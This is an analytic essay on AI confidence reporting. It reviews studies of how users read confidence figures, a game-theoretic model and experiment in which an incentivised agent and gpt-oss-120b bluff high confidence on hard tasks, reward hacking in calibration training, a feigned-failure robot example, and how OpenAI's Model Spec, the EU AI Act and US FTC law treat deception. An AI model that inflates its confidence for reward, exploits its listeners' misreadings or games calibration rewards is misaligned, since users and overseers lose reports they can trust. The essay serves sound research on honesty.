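There is good evidence that people can learn to interpret an AI's confidence figures from feedback. Li and Steyvers told participants after each of 50 trials whether the AI had been right. The AI's figures were evenly spread in one group, too high in another and too low in a third. In a fourth, they were reversed, so high confidence meant the AI was probably wrong. In the first three groups, participants' accuracy rose from between 55% and 62% in the first ten trials to between 86% and 88% in the last ten. In the reversed group,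 it rose from 42% to 69%. Participants who saw the evenly spread figures also had to learn that these were not literal probabilities, and they did. By the formula that generated the figures, an answer marked 60% was right about 96% of the time.

However, this kind of learning requires prompt feedback and a signal whose meaning stays the same. People who ask a chatbot about medication may never find out whether the answer was right. And as Liu and Cohan found, the confidence behind a hedge varies between kinds of task.

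A rule that covers only what the system says also allows it to say nothing about its confidence. Steyvers's default explanations may have complied with such a rule, since they stated no confidence, but people still trusted them too much. Earlier work that Rathi and colleagues cite found that people rely on plain answers even more than on answers with confident wording. A designer could require a confidence statement in every answer and forbid padding. But the reason for those requirements would be that people misread answers without them, so the designer would already have accepted some responsibility for how people interpret the system.

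### Correcting likely misreadings

A stricter rule would require the system to correct misreadings it has good reason to expect. It could follow "60%" with "so I expect to be wrong on four out of ten questions like this". For users who assume a confident answer has been verified, it could add that it has not checked the answer against any source. Warren and colleagues similarly recommend explaining what a confidence score represents and how the system calculated it.

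A requirement to correct common misreadings is still a rule about what the system does. The system complies once it gives a true and clear correction, even if the user ignores it. Designers can also find these misreadings by interviewing people in advance, so the system doesn't need a profile of each user.

But corrections take space and attention. Longer explanations made Steyvers's participants more confident, so a paragraph of caveats might make an answer look more thorough instead of less certain. People can also overreact, as participants in Li and colleagues' experiment did when they learned that their AI was overconfident.

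The rule also needs a threshold for when to correct a misreading, because almost any sentence will confuse someone, and a system that corrected every possible misunderstanding would be unusable. A reasonable threshold would depend on how common the misreading is and how much harm it could do, so the system might correct one about a drug dose but not one about watering a houseplant. Designers therefore need evidence about how often users misread and what harm results in order to write the rule, but the system can follow it without knowing what any particular user ends up believing.

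### Choosing words the user will understand

The most demanding rule would require the system to choose the wording that brings a particular user's confidence in its answer as close as possible to the system's own estimate of its chance of being right. This is the outcome target with the system's estimate in place of its true reliability. Nobody can tell from the message alone whether the system has complied, because "probably" may satisfy the rule with one user and break it with another.

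Researchers have built this dependence on the listener into definitions and training. *Linguistic Calibration of Long-Form Generations* (2024) calls a model calibrated when its text lets a reader make calibrated forecasts. *LACIE* (2024) trains a model so that a simulated listener ends up with calibrated answers, however that listener interprets the wording.

If the non-deception rule includes a duty to prevent misunderstanding, it can require the kind of false statement it was supposed to forbid. Suppose a system estimates that it has a 50% chance of being right, and its user has the average values that Li and Steyvers found. If the system says "50%", the user believes 65%. To make the user believe 50%, the system would have to say about 30%. Once the user had learned to read the figures literally, the same adjustment would make them trust the system too little.

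A defender of the constraint could require only that the system's statements be true in their ordinary meaning. That works for percentages, because 30% does not mean 50%, even if a user reads it that way. It works less well for hedges, because the meaning of "probably" depends on how people use and understand it. A system therefore needs some information about its audience to hedge honestly, just as it does to choose which language to use.

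An AI system could choose its words by how speakers of the language understand them on average, instead of modelling each user. *Teaching Language Models to Faithfully Express their Uncertainty* (2025) does this by choosing hedges according to a meta-analysis of how people interpret 35 common expressions. The non-deception rule then depends on a shared convention, and the system can comply even when an unusual listener misunderstands.

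But an average can hide a lot of disagreement. If half of a phrase's readers take it to mean 5% and the other half 45%, the average is 25%, and every reader is 20 points away from it. Researchers may also remove some of this disagreement when they build their datasets. Tao and colleagues collected 50,000 ratings of hedged sentences and kept 12,762, partly by discarding ratings far from the average for their level of confidence. Some raters had clearly misunderstood the instructions, but others may have understood the sentences differently.

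### The risk of modelling the user

Fitting the wording to each user requires predicting f(m), the belief that this user will form. The same prediction makes manipulation easier, because a system that can find the message that leads a user to believe 60% can also find the one that leads them to believe 90%. Only the target changes, as it did with Li and Yin's altered explanations.

A system can learn to exploit its listener even when nobody tells it to mislead. In *Calibrate your listeners!* (2021), researchers trained speaker models to communicate with an overconfident simulated listener. The speakers learned to exploit that overconfidence by using language in odd ways that did not work with other listeners. Training them with a group of different listeners avoided the problem. The listeners were simulated, so the results don't show how easily a system could exploit a particular person's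 misreadings.

This is a good reason for caution about modelling individual users, but a weaker objection to studying how people in general misread a system. Steyvers's simulated repair used the same three phrases for everyone, and it closed 71% of the calibration gap for GPT-3.5 and 48% for PaLM 2. Averaged over all the ranges tested, the gap for GPT-3.5 still fell by 38%. A system can also detect which language its user is writing in without a hidden profile.

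Some users will still misunderstand wording that works for most people. A system can find out by asking them what they take "60%" to mean. If a user says it means the answer has probably been checked, the system can correct the mistake openly, and the user can see why.

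## An agent that is paid when users rely on it

The models in Steyvers's experiments gained nothing when people trusted them too much, but developers of commercial systems often do gain, because they earn more when people use their systems. *The Confidence Game* (Arghal, Sarkar and Saeedi Bidokhti, 2026) models an agent that knows its chance of success and earns a fee whenever a user relies on it. Under this incentive, the agent does not report its confidence honestly, and even a well-informed user cannot recover most of the resulting loss.

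### The rules

The game has two rounds, each with a new task. The numbers here are from Arghal and colleagues' experiments. A completed task is worth 1.00 to the user. They can do the task themselves, which always works but takes 0.50 in effort, or delegate it to the agent for a fee of 0.10, which they pay even if the agent fails. Delegating is the better choice when the agent's chance of success is above 60%.

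The agent privately learns that chance, which is 85% for an easy task and 15% for a hard one. It then reports either high or low confidence. Agents differ in ability and honesty, and the user can see neither. An able agent finds 80% of its tasks easy, and a less able one finds 20% easy. An honest agent always reports the truth, while a strategic agent sends whichever report earns it more in fees.

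The user starts with beliefs about how likely the agent is to be honest and how likely it is to be able to do the task, and updates both after every report and outcome. But a user who does the task alone never finds out whether the agent would have succeeded.

### One round in numbers

Suppose half of all agents are honest, half are able, and the user knows this. Half of the tasks are then easy. If every agent reported honestly, the user would delegate the easy tasks for an expected 0.85 − 0.10 = 0.75 and do the hard ones themselves for 0.50, for an average of 0.625 per round. With no agent they would get 0.50, so honest agents are worth 0.125 per round.

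Now suppose that strategic agents report high confidence on everything. The user gets a high report for every easy task and half of the hard ones, so a third of high reports are for hard tasks. The chance of success after a high report falls from 85% to about 62%. That is still just enough to justify delegating, but the user's average payoff falls to 0.5125, which means bluffing eliminates 90% of the agents' value.

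This user isn't naive. They know how common strategic agents are and how those agents behave, and they respond as well as anyone could.

### Why honest reporting unravels

In the last round, a strategic agent with a hard task loses nothing by giving a high report. It earns the fee, and there is no later round in which a failure could hurt it.

In the first round, the agent might lose the user's trust after a failure. But if the user assumes that every agent reports honestly, the agent can bluff without losing that trust. The user takes a high report to mean that the task is easy and, since 15% of easy tasks fail anyway, attributes a failure to bad luck.

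An agent that tells the truth about a hard task, however, loses the fee and looks less able, because able agents get fewer hard tasks. A user who starts out 50% confident that the agent is able would drop to 20% after a low report and rise to 80% after a high one. An equilibrium is a pair of strategies that neither side would gain by changing. Honest reporting is not one, because an agent gains by being dishonest when the user assumes it is honest.

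The proof excludes final rounds in which the user rejects every report even though both sides would do better otherwise. If such rounds are allowed, honest reporting is possible in the first round, but only when the agent earns the same whichever report it sends.

### Reputation as a check

A failure does hurt the agent once the user expects bluffing. Suppose the user who thinks half of agents are honest expects every strategic agent to bluff. After a high report and a failure, their belief that the agent is honest drops from 50% to 13%, and they stop delegating. After a low report, it rises to 100%, because only an honest agent sends one.

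A strategic agent with a hard task can therefore take the fee now, with a 15% chance of keeping the user's trust and earning another, or give it up now and be sure of one next round. If δ is the weight it puts on the present round and 1 − δ the weight on the next, it bluffs when

0.10δ + 0.15 × 0.10(1 − δ) > 0.10(1 − δ)

which is true when δ is above about 0.46.

More patient agents bluff less, but they don't stop. Under Arghal and colleagues' equations, a patient agent facing this user still bluffs on about 65% of its hard tasks, and making it even more patient would not lower that share. A low report reveals that the task is hard, which lowers the user's estimate of the agent's ability. It earns the user's trust only because so few strategic agents send one. If they sent low reports more often, each report would be weaker evidence of honesty and would no longer be worth the lost fee.

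A good reputation can even let an agent keep bluffing. Suppose the user is 90% sure that the agent is honest and 90% sure that it is capable. A failed bluff lowers their belief in its honesty only to about 75%, and they keep delegating to it. The agent then bluffs on every hard task, however patient it is.

Smaller exaggerations than these are also slow to show up in an agent's record. According to *The Endogeneity of Miscalibration* (Lovén and Tarkoma, 2026), the number of outcomes needed to detect an overstatement grows with the inverse square of its size, so an overstatement half as large takes about four times as many outcomes to detect.

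### When under-reporting pays

Strategic agents can also gain by reporting low confidence on easy tasks, but only if the user treats "low" as at least as good a sign as "high". Honest agents make this difficult because they report high confidence on every easy task, so strategic agents have to outnumber them. If 30% of agents are honest, for example, the strategic ones must report high confidence on hard tasks at least 43 percentage points more often than on easy ones.

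Under-reporting therefore occurs only alongside over-reporting, and only if the user believes that most agents are strategic. This result describes what is possible in equilibrium, and the experiments do not really test it.

### A language model in the agent's place

Arghal and colleagues then gave the agent's role to gpt-oss-120b, an open model that OpenAI released in 2025. The prompt stated the model's true chance of success, so any false report came from the incentives and not from a wrong estimate of that chance. The researchers varied the user's beliefs and the weight on the present round, and collected 3,999 valid answers.

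The model reported high confidence on 56% of the tasks that it had only a 15% chance of completing. It almost never understated its chances on easy tasks, reporting high confidence on 98% of them. The rate of bluffing varied widely with the wording of the prompt. This version produced the least bluffing of the five for which the researchers give a rate, and another produced 86%.

The prompt also described the model as a strategic agent whose signal need not match the truth, and instructed it to maximise its payoff. The experiment therefore shows that the model will bluff when told to pursue a goal that bluffing helps it achieve, but not how often a model would bluff without those instructions.

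Where the theory predicts bluffing on every hard task, the model bluffed on about 72% of them. It seems to have underestimated how much the user would trust it. When a high report was certain to lead to delegation, the model put the chance at 68% on average. It also predicted that a failure would damage its reputation even where trust would have survived. A model that predicted users more accurately might well bluff more.

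In a second experiment, the model had to estimate its own chances of answering correctly. It answered multiple-choice mathematics questions once when simply asked to state its confidence and once as a player in the game.

| | Asked plainly | Asked in the game |
|---|---|---|
| Average stated confidence | 82.2% | 85.8% |
| Accuracy | 72.6% | 66.5% |
| Overconfidence | 9.6 points | 19.2 points |
| Extra confidence when right | 28.5 points | 13.9 points |
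| Accuracy when at least 90% confident | 86.8% | 74.0% |

The game doubled the model's overconfidence, but only about a third of the increase came from higher stated confidence. The rest came from a drop in accuracy, which the researchers could not explain. The model's confidence also became only half as useful for telling its right answers from its wrong ones (fourth row). This is better evidence of distortion because it doesn't depend on why accuracy fell.

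### What users lose

To estimate how much the bluffing harms users, Arghal and colleagues combined the model's measured behaviour in the first experiment with two simulated users: a naive user, who believes every report, and a sophisticated user, who knows how often strategic agents bluff and responds optimally.

The naive user loses 68% of the gains that honest agents would have brought. The sophisticated user also loses 71% of that amount, or about 48% of the potential gains, because the reports no longer carry the information. Knowing about the bluffing recovers only the other 20% of the potential gains. Scepticism helps least when users trust the agent most, and when they are 90% sure that it is honest, 95% of the loss is unrecoverable.

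Greater ability makes up for some of this. If every agent is strategic, a naive user is worse off than with no agent unless at least 64% of agents are able. Even if all agents are able, that user loses 36% of the gains.

These figures rest on strong assumptions. The researchers measured only the first round and assumed that strategic agents always bluff in the second, where about two-thirds of the naive user's loss occurs. They also assumed that less able agents behave like an able one, although the less able agents bluffed 11 points less often in a separate check. No people took part, and real users might ignore good advice as well as bad, as many of Vodrahalli's participants did.

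### Distortion that a user can undo

The unrecoverable loss comes from giving the same report for good and bad prospects, not from exaggeration itself. Suppose strategic agents could report any percentage, and consider again the user who knows that half of agents are honest and half are able.

| Strategic agent's report when the chance is 85% | Strategic agent's report when the chance is 15% | What an informed user can infer | Value of the agents per round |
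|---|---|---|---|
| 85% | 15% | The true chance | 0.125 |
| 95% | 25% | The true chance | 0.125 |
| 85% | 85% | An average of 62% after "85%" | 0.0125 |

An agent that reports 95% when the true value is 85%, and 25% when it is 15%, is exaggerating. But a user who knows the pattern can still recover the true values, because each one has its own report. The same is true of the inflation function that Vodrahalli and colleagues fitted. If the agent reports 85% in both cases, the user cannot tell which value is the true one.

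In practice the distinction is less clear, because exaggerated reports eventually reach the top of the scale. In the mathematics experiment, 56% of the model's reports in the game were exactly 100%, and no formula could separate the good answers from the bad ones among them.

*Capability Advertisement as a Market for Lemons* (2026) describes networks in which AI agents hire one another based on advertised skills. By design, an agent either lists a skill or doesn't, so a weak agent can post the same advertisement as a strong one. Errors also compound when agents work in a chain. If three agents are each right 85% of the time, the final result is right only about 61% of the time.

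The user benefits less from an agent that bluffs, so designers have a reason to require truthful reports even if they care only about results and reject Nozick's case for constraints.

The argument counts only against rewarding an agent for reliance, and a system whose goal was accurate trust would have no such reward. If accuracy is measured task by task, that goal also favours honest reports in this game, because a belief of 62% is far off for both easy and hard tasks. Measuring average trust instead would hide the problem completely. The informed user expects high reports to succeed 62% of the time, and they do, so that user's trust is perfectly calibrated even though the agent is almost worthless to them.

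The argument also doesn't rule out one-to-one exaggeration when every user knows the formula. The practice is still objectionable because many users won't know the formula, and people can overcorrect when they find out about the exaggeration, as they did in Li and colleagues' experiment.

### Paying for accuracy instead

Designers could try to outweigh the agent's fee with a reward for accurate reports. A scoring rule pays a forecaster based on the forecast and the outcome. It is called proper if forecasters get their best expected score by reporting what they believe.

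A common example is the Brier score, a penalty equal to the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, with success counted as 1 and failure as 0. Any gap between the stated probability and the true chance adds its square to the expected penalty, as it does when designers score a user's belief against outcomes, so the agent does best by reporting the true chance. On a hard task in the Confidence Game, the agent's average penalty would be 0.13 for reporting the true chance and 0.62 for claiming 85%.

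This can work well in training when nothing else depends on the report. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, trained a small language model with a reward of one point for a correct answer, minus the Brier penalty on its stated confidence. On questions that required combining facts from several passages, its calibration error was 0.03, compared with 0.37 for a model rewarded only for correct answers, and the two models were about equally accurate.

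With the Brier penalty alone, a model that has a 60% chance of being right expects to lose 0.24 points if it tries its best and reports its confidence honestly, but it loses nothing if it gives an answer it knows is wrong and states 0% confidence. *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration* (Tan, Lin and colleagues, 2026) shows that this kind of cheating can happen on real datasets. Damani's formula prevents it by balancing the two rewards, but multiplying the penalty by anything greater than one would bring the incentive back.

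### When the reporter has a stake in the decision

Proper scoring rules assume that the forecaster cares only about the score. *Eliciting Forecasts from Self-interested Experts* (Boutilier, 2011) gives the example of a mayor deciding whether to hold a ceremony in a park or rent a banquet hall. She asks a weather forecaster for the chance of rain, but the forecaster is related to the hall's owner. The forecaster may overstate the chance of rain to send business to the family, even if this slightly worsens the score.

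The Confidence Game has the same structure. Suppose the agent plays a single round, can report any percentage as its chance of success, and pays its Brier penalty as a fine. The user delegates whenever the report is at least 60%, and the agent then earns a fee of 0.10. If the agent's true chance is 15%, claiming 60% would add 0.20 to its expected fine, which is more than the fee, so it tells the truth. An agent with a 40% chance would add only 0.04, so it claims 60%. Every agent with a chance between about 28% and 60% does the same, and the user delegates to all of them.

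Boutilier's solution is a compensation rule, an extra payment that offsets whatever the forecaster gains from the decision. Here, the designer could pay the agent the same fee whether or not the user delegates, so that only accuracy affects its income. To set the compensation, the designer has to know what the agent stands to gain. If that is uncertain, the rule can limit how far the forecaster strays from the truth but cannot guarantee honesty.

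Lovén and Tarkoma keep the agent's stake in being hired but raise the reported chance of success that the user requires before delegating. If the user requires about 92%, an agent with exactly a 60% chance would have to overstate it by 32 points, and the extra fine would cancel the fee. Exaggerating is worthwhile for agents with better chances but not for those with worse ones, so the user hires exactly the right agents.

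But an agent with a 65% chance and one with a 90% chance now both report 92%. This does no harm if the user only needs to decide whether to delegate, but it matters if someone else relies on the number, such as a clinician reading a triage score. The bar also has to match the agent's stake. With a fee above 0.16, even an agent with a chance slightly below 60% would gain by claiming 100%, so no bar could separate good prospects from bad ones. Lovén and Tarkoma prove that any approval rule that sorts agents perfectly by their reports also gives some of them a reason to misreport.

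Scoring rules have two further limits, even if the designer knows the stake. *Proper and Optimal Scoring Rules for Risk-Averse Agents* (2026) points out that a rule that is proper for a forecaster who cares only about the average payment may not be proper for one who dislikes risk. A score also requires an outcome, and in the Confidence Game there is none when the user does the task alone. In training, developers could get that outcome by having the agent attempt every task.

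A rule against deceptive reports would apply whatever the size of the fee, although the agent could still steer users by choosing which truths to mention. Enforcing the rule requires a way to find out the agent's own estimate. The mathematics experiment suggests a simple way to check this, by asking the same question with and without the incentive and comparing the answers. This would catch an agent that inflates its confidence only when it has something to gain, unless the agent recognised the test and gave the inflated figure both times.

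## Rules as written: OpenAI's Model Spec, the EU ban and US consumer law

A rule against deceptive AI can define a violation by the act itself, the intention behind it, what the audience comes to believe, or the harm that follows. OpenAI's Model Spec relies mostly on intention. The European Union bans manipulative AI only where it causes significant harm or is likely to. Under US consumer law, the test is whether reasonable people would be misled, whatever the company intended. An act can therefore break one of these rules and comply with the others.

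### What OpenAI tells its models

The Model Spec is OpenAI's public description of how its models should behave. The latest version, dated 29 October 2026, arranges its guidance around five values, according to OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*. One is honesty and transparency, which Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) describes as being truthful about what the model knows, does and is uncertain about. Another is human agency, which means strengthening people's ability to understand, choose and act for themselves.

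The new version changed the Model Spec's arrangement more than its substance. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, found the old and new versions similar in philosophy and practice. The detailed rules described here come from the October 2025 edition (OpenAI, 2025), and some may have changed since. For example, OpenAI has moved the rule on controlling side effects to a lower level of authority.

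Those levels determine who can set a rule aside. Nobody can override a root-level rule in a conversation, and only OpenAI can override a system-level one. Developers who build products on the model can override developer-level rules. Developers and users can both override a user-level rule, but only with an explicit instruction. Context alone can override a guideline. For example, someone who asks the model to talk like a realistic pirate implicitly lifts the guideline against swearing.

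| Subject | Rule in the October 2025 edition | Who can override it |
|---|---|---|
| Misleading users | Make no intentionally untrue statements | A developer or user, explicitly |
| Omission | Do not deliberately withhold information that would materially change the user's understanding | A developer or user, explicitly |
| Steering | Never steer the user in pursuit of the model's own agenda | A developer or user can request a one-sided view, because neutrality is a user-level default |
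| Uncertainty | Express it when it would, or should, affect what the user does | A developer or user, explicitly or through context |

The rules on misleading and omission both depend on intention. Under the omission rule, what the model must disclose also depends on what would change the user's understanding. This rule would forbid Mary's answer to John, in which she truthfully said her ex-boyfriend was ill but left out her date with him the night before.

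OpenAI's Model Spec rules out the usual argument for a helpful falsehood, that the listener will be better off. In one of its examples, a user who has cheated on his girlfriend asks whether she will ever forgive him. The model may not reassure him that she will, even to reduce his anxiety.

But an explicit instruction can excuse a misleading answer. In another example, a developer has built a bot called Fred on GPT-4 and tells it to conceal this. When a user asks whether it runs on GPT-4, Fred is allowed to reply that it isn't sure. The user has not agreed to the concealment and may not know about it. OpenAI adds that using a model to mislead people may break its separate usage policies, in which case OpenAI can act against the developer.

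The honesty rule is therefore a default, and much weaker than one of Nozick's side constraints. A model that followed a developer's instruction to inflate its confidence would not break the rule. OpenAI goes further in its own consumer products, such as ChatGPT, where it commits not to let customisation override anything above the guideline level. Mowshowitz found this commitment, one of the Spec's "red-line principles", unchanged in the new version.

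An override by the user is easier to defend than one by the developer, because a user who asks for inflated figures, knowing that they respond too weakly to accurate ones, has consented to the inflation.

Confidential instructions create another exception. OpenAI ranks the possible responses from best to worst: a good answer, a refusal, a lie of omission, an outright lie and a disclosure of the secret. A model may lie only as a last resort, typically when someone probes it with a series of questions and even a refusal would reveal the secret. It may not lie to protect an instruction that isn't marked confidential.

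### Steering and uncertainty

The rule against steering covers psychological manipulation, concealing relevant facts and selective emphasis. Srinivasan and Thomason's assistant used selective emphasis to influence trust, giving trusting users reasons for doubt and sceptical users reasons for confidence. This policy would serve the model's own agenda if the model adopted it unprompted, and the developer's if the developer asked for it. The Spec also forbids a model to pursue goals covertly without disclosure and consent "at the relevant authority level", which may sometimes be the developer's level rather than the user's.

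The October 2026 version of the Model Spec adds a passage, which Mowshowitz quotes, that distinguishes helping people reflect from deciding for them. A model may point out that a user might regret an angry email, but it must not treat its prediction of what the user would eventually decide as a decision the user has already made. This warning is relevant to any system that aims for its user to hold certain beliefs. A designer who inflates a system's stated confidence because users would "really" prefer the right answer is relying on such a prediction.

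The guideline on uncertainty comes closest to an outcome target. OpenAI tells the model to consider how uncertain it is, how a wrong answer could harm the user, and whether a warning would or should change what the user does. By default, the model should express uncertainty in ordinary phrases such as "I think" and should not give percentages unless asked. Most users will therefore see hedges. Terranova's and Liu and Cohan's results show that the meaning of hedges varies between readers and between tasks.

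OpenAI also ranks the results from best to worst: a confident right answer, a hedged right answer, no answer, a hedged wrong answer and a confident wrong answer. This order does not settle when to hedge. Suppose the five results score 4, 3, 2, 1 and 0 points, and the model has a probability p of being right. Its expected scores are

- 4p for a confident answer,
- 1 + 2p for a hedged answer, and
- 2 for no answer.

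With these scores, hedging is never the best choice, because the model should answer confidently when p is above 50% and not answer when p is below 50%. If a confident wrong answer scores −4 instead of 0, the ranking stays the same, but the expected score for a confident answer becomes 8p − 4. Hedging is then best when p is between 50% and about 83%. Whoever trains a model on this ranking has to decide how much worse each result is than the next, and that decision largely determines how often the model expresses doubt.

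OpenAI has since given more attention to what users believe about the model itself. Its *Model Release Notes* record that an August 2026 update added a section called "Be clear about capabilities and limits". This is a useful addition to a rule about confidence, because users could know how likely one answer is to be right and still be wrong about what the model can do.

### Judging falsehoods without judging intentions

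OpenAI's honesty rule is hard to enforce from outside, because an auditor has to show that a false statement was intentional. *Truthful AI* (Evans, Cotton-Barratt and colleagues, 2021) proposes a standard that avoids this problem. The standard would hold AI systems responsible for "negligent falsehoods", meaning statements that are unacceptably likely to be false when the system could feasibly have recognised this. It doesn't matter whether the system believed the statement, or has beliefs at all.

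Under the *Truthful AI* standard, a system that claims 90% confidence but is right 60% of the time is at fault if ordinary testing would have revealed the error, even if the mistake was honest. This gives developers a reason to test, whereas a rule about intention gives them some reason to avoid learning about such errors.

An auditor can check a system's stated confidence without looking inside it, given enough answers. One wrong answer does not refute a claim of 80%. But if a system marks 20 answers as 80% likely to be right, about 16 should be right, with a standard deviation of 1.8, so getting only 12 right would be suspicious. With 100 answers, getting only 60 right would be five standard deviations below the expected 80, which is very unlikely to happen by chance. The calculation assumes that the errors are independent, so 100 versions of the same question would be much weaker evidence.

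The standard has two weaknesses for judging trust. It applies to statements, so a system can comply while misleading people through its actions or a careful selection of truths. Someone must also decide what is true, which is easy for a system's own success rate but much harder for contested political or scientific claims. Evans and colleagues warn that the bodies that judge truth could become tools of censorship or propaganda.

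The Model Spec has a partial counterpart in a separate user-level rule, under which models should make sure their factual claims are correct and should look things up, hedge or decline when they aren't confident enough. OpenAI thus treats a careless falsehood as a mistake and a deliberate one as dishonesty, while *Truthful AI* applies one standard to both.

### The European ban on manipulation

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, is binding law. Article 5 prohibits certain uses of AI outright, and the prohibitions have applied since 2 February 2025. Breaking them can lead to a fine of up to €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. Article 5(1)(a) deals with manipulation and deception. For the ban to apply, four conditions must hold together:

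1. The AI system uses subliminal techniques, or purposefully manipulative or deceptive ones.
2. The technique has the objective or the effect of materially distorting people's behaviour.
3. It does so by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision, and they take a decision they would not otherwise have taken.
4. This causes significant harm to them or to others, or is reasonably likely to.

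The European Commission published guidelines on interpreting these conditions in February 2025. They are not binding, and the EU's Court of Justice has the final say on what the Act means. Under the guidelines, deceptive techniques involve presenting false or misleading information with the aim or effect of deceiving people and influencing them in ways that undermine their free choice. The Commission notes that a system can learn manipulative techniques from its training data, or from human feedback that rewards them, without anyone intending it, although the word "purposefully" in the Act suggests that someone must have planned the technique. The persuasive long explanations in Steyvers's study may have come from such feedback, but they fell far short of the other conditions.

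Either objective or effect can satisfy the second condition, so a regulator who cannot show what a company was trying to do can rely on what happened to users. If a company set out to distort behaviour, the fact that most users ignored the attempt is no defence, as long as significant harm was still reasonably likely.

The Commission interprets "materially distorting" using the EU's older law on unfair commercial practices, which protects consumers' ability to make informed decisions. Ordinary persuasion is allowed. A system that openly presents good arguments may change someone's decision, but it does so by informing them.

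The requirement of harm narrows the ban most. The harm can be physical, psychological or financial, and the Commission considers how severe it is, how many people it affects, how vulnerable they are, and whether it can be undone. Small harms can add up over time. According to the Act's introductory text, nobody needs to have intended the harm.

In one of the Commission's examples of how the harm condition applies, a therapeutic chatbot uses subliminal techniques to steer people towards healthier habits, such as quitting smoking. The users may suffer some discomfort and strain, but the Commission concludes that significant harm is not likely, because the discomfort is temporary and the health benefit outweighs it. The same reasoning would allow much of the paternalism that a non-deception constraint forbids.

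The Act is less clear about techniques that help most people but seriously harm a few. Suppose a medical system inflates its confidence, and over 1,000 diagnoses this prevents 30 errors but causes 10 new ones. Average accuracy improves, but the Act refers to significant harm to a person or a group and has no provision for offsetting one patient's injury with another's benefit. In the smoking example, the people who bear the discomfort also benefit. A regulator could reasonably treat the medical case differently, because the ten misdiagnosed patients get nothing in return.

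### Over-reliance under Article 14

Article 14 of the same Act comes closer to calibrated trust. It applies to high-risk AI systems, which include many of those used in hiring, credit scoring and medical devices. Providers must design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the people overseeing a system must be able to understand what it can and cannot do, interpret its output correctly, and decide to disregard that output. They must also be able to "remain aware" of automation bias, the tendency to rely on a machine's output automatically or too much.

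The duty concerns the overseer's understanding, but the provider only has to supply a system, with suitable tools and information, that makes good oversight possible. It does not have to achieve a particular level of trust. A bank employee who has all of this and still accepts every recommendation may be relying on the system too much without the provider breaking the rule.

Article 14 mentions over-reliance but not under-reliance. Only the more general duty to enable correct interpretation covers people who ignore a good system, as Vodrahalli's participants often did. The squared-error target counts both mistakes equally.

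Most of the Act's high-risk duties were originally due to apply from 2 August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them, until December 2027 at the latest for uses such as hiring and credit scoring, and until August 2028 for AI in products such as medical devices. The postponement would affect when Article 14 binds a given provider, but not when the ban in Article 5 applies.

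### The reasonable consumer in US law

The United States has no general federal statute on deceptive AI, but the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against deceptive business practices of any kind. Its 1983 *Policy Statement on Deception* sets out the test. A representation, omission or practice is deceptive if

- it is likely to mislead consumers,
- those consumers are acting reasonably in the circumstances, and
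- the point is material, which means it is likely to affect their choice of a product or how they use it.

The FTC does not have to prove that the company meant to mislead anyone or that anyone was misled. It considers a claim's likely effect on its audience, so if a company aims a claim at children or terminally ill people, the FTC judges it from the point of view of a reasonable member of that group.

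The word "reasonable" excludes some misunderstandings. In a 1963 decision, the FTC said that a company is not liable just because a few people believe that all Danish pastry comes from Denmark. But an interpretation can be reasonable even if most people don't share it. When a claim has two reasonable meanings and one is false, the seller is responsible for the false one. The FTC asks whether a claim misleads a "significant minority", but it hasn't set a percentage. In a 1973 case about Firestone's tyre advertisements, a federal appeals court suggested that misleading 10% or 15% of buyers could be enough.

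Accurate wording is therefore no defence if reasonable people take it to mean something false. Small print is no defence either, because a correction has to be clear enough to change the impression that the main claim gives. That would be a useful standard for a chatbot that states its confidence in large type but explains the figure three clicks away.

The FTC treats a deception as injurious if it is material, meaning that people would have chosen differently without it, even if what they chose was worth the money. A user who copies a correct answer because of an inflated figure is injured in this sense. This is nearly the reverse of the European Commission's smoking example, where the benefit takes the technique outside the EU ban.

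The FTC has already applied the test to a claim about an AI system's reliability. In April 2025 it announced a case against Workado, which had advertised its detector of AI-written text as 98% accurate. According to the FTC, independent testing found that the detector was 53% accurate on general-purpose text. The case concerned an advertisement, and it is less settled whether each answer a chatbot gives, with its stated confidence, also counts as a claim by the company.

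Silence is harder to classify as deception. An omission can be deceptive when it turns what the company did say into a half-truth. But in a 1984 decision about International Harvester tractors, the FTC held that a seller generally does not deceive consumers merely by failing to correct a belief it did nothing to create. Such cases fall under a separate unfairness test, which requires a substantial injury that consumers could not reasonably avoid and that other benefits do not outweigh. A chatbot that answers without stating its confidence might fall under either test, depending on whether its manner implies that the answer is reliable.

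### Three acts under the rules

The table applies each text to the robot that drops bottles on purpose, the inflated confidence that improves people's answers, and the honest "60%" that a user reads as 80%. No court or regulator appears to have ruled on any of these three examples. The Article 14 row applies only if the system is high-risk, and the FTC row only if the product is sold to consumers.

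| | Feigned failure | Inflated confidence that helps | Honest figure that users misread |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model Spec | Forbidden unless someone with authority explicitly asks for it | Forbidden unless someone with authority explicitly asks for it | Allowed, unless the model deliberately withholds a correction |
| *Truthful AI* | Not covered, because the robot makes no statement | A breach, if the system could have known the figure was wrong | Allowed |
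| Article 5(1)(a) | Not banned unless significant harm is likely | Not banned unless significant harm is likely | Not banned, because the technique is not deceptive |
| Article 14 | Conflicts with showing overseers what the system can do | Conflicts with helping overseers interpret the output | Provider must help overseers interpret the figure |
| FTC test | Probably deceptive | Probably deceptive | Deceptive if a significant minority of reasonable consumers would be misled |

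OpenAI wrote the Model Spec mainly for language models, but it applies to actions as well as words. It tells models to be forthright about their capabilities and to avoid deceptive behaviour. A model that controlled Chen's robot arm and dropped bottles it could easily hold would mislead its partner about what it can do.

The same failure probably counts as a deceptive technique under the EU ban. A false impression leads the partner to step in at the glass, which they might not otherwise have done. But the only consequences are a little extra work and an unbroken glass. The harm condition could be met if a hospital robot feigned failures until the nurses stopped using it for lifting, and one of them was injured lifting a patient alone.

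Under the FTC's test, the good result would not excuse either false signal. An owner who sees a household robot drop bottles will use it differently, so the false impression is material. The agency might well decide that such a case was too low a priority to bring.

The texts differ most on the honest figure. It is accurate, so it satisfies *Truthful AI*, and the ban in Article 5 does not cover it. Under the Model Spec, the outcome depends on what evidence the model has about the user. If it has good evidence that this user takes "60%" to mean that somebody has checked the answer, and it stays silent so that the user will keep relying on it, it is deliberately withholding something that would change the user's understanding.

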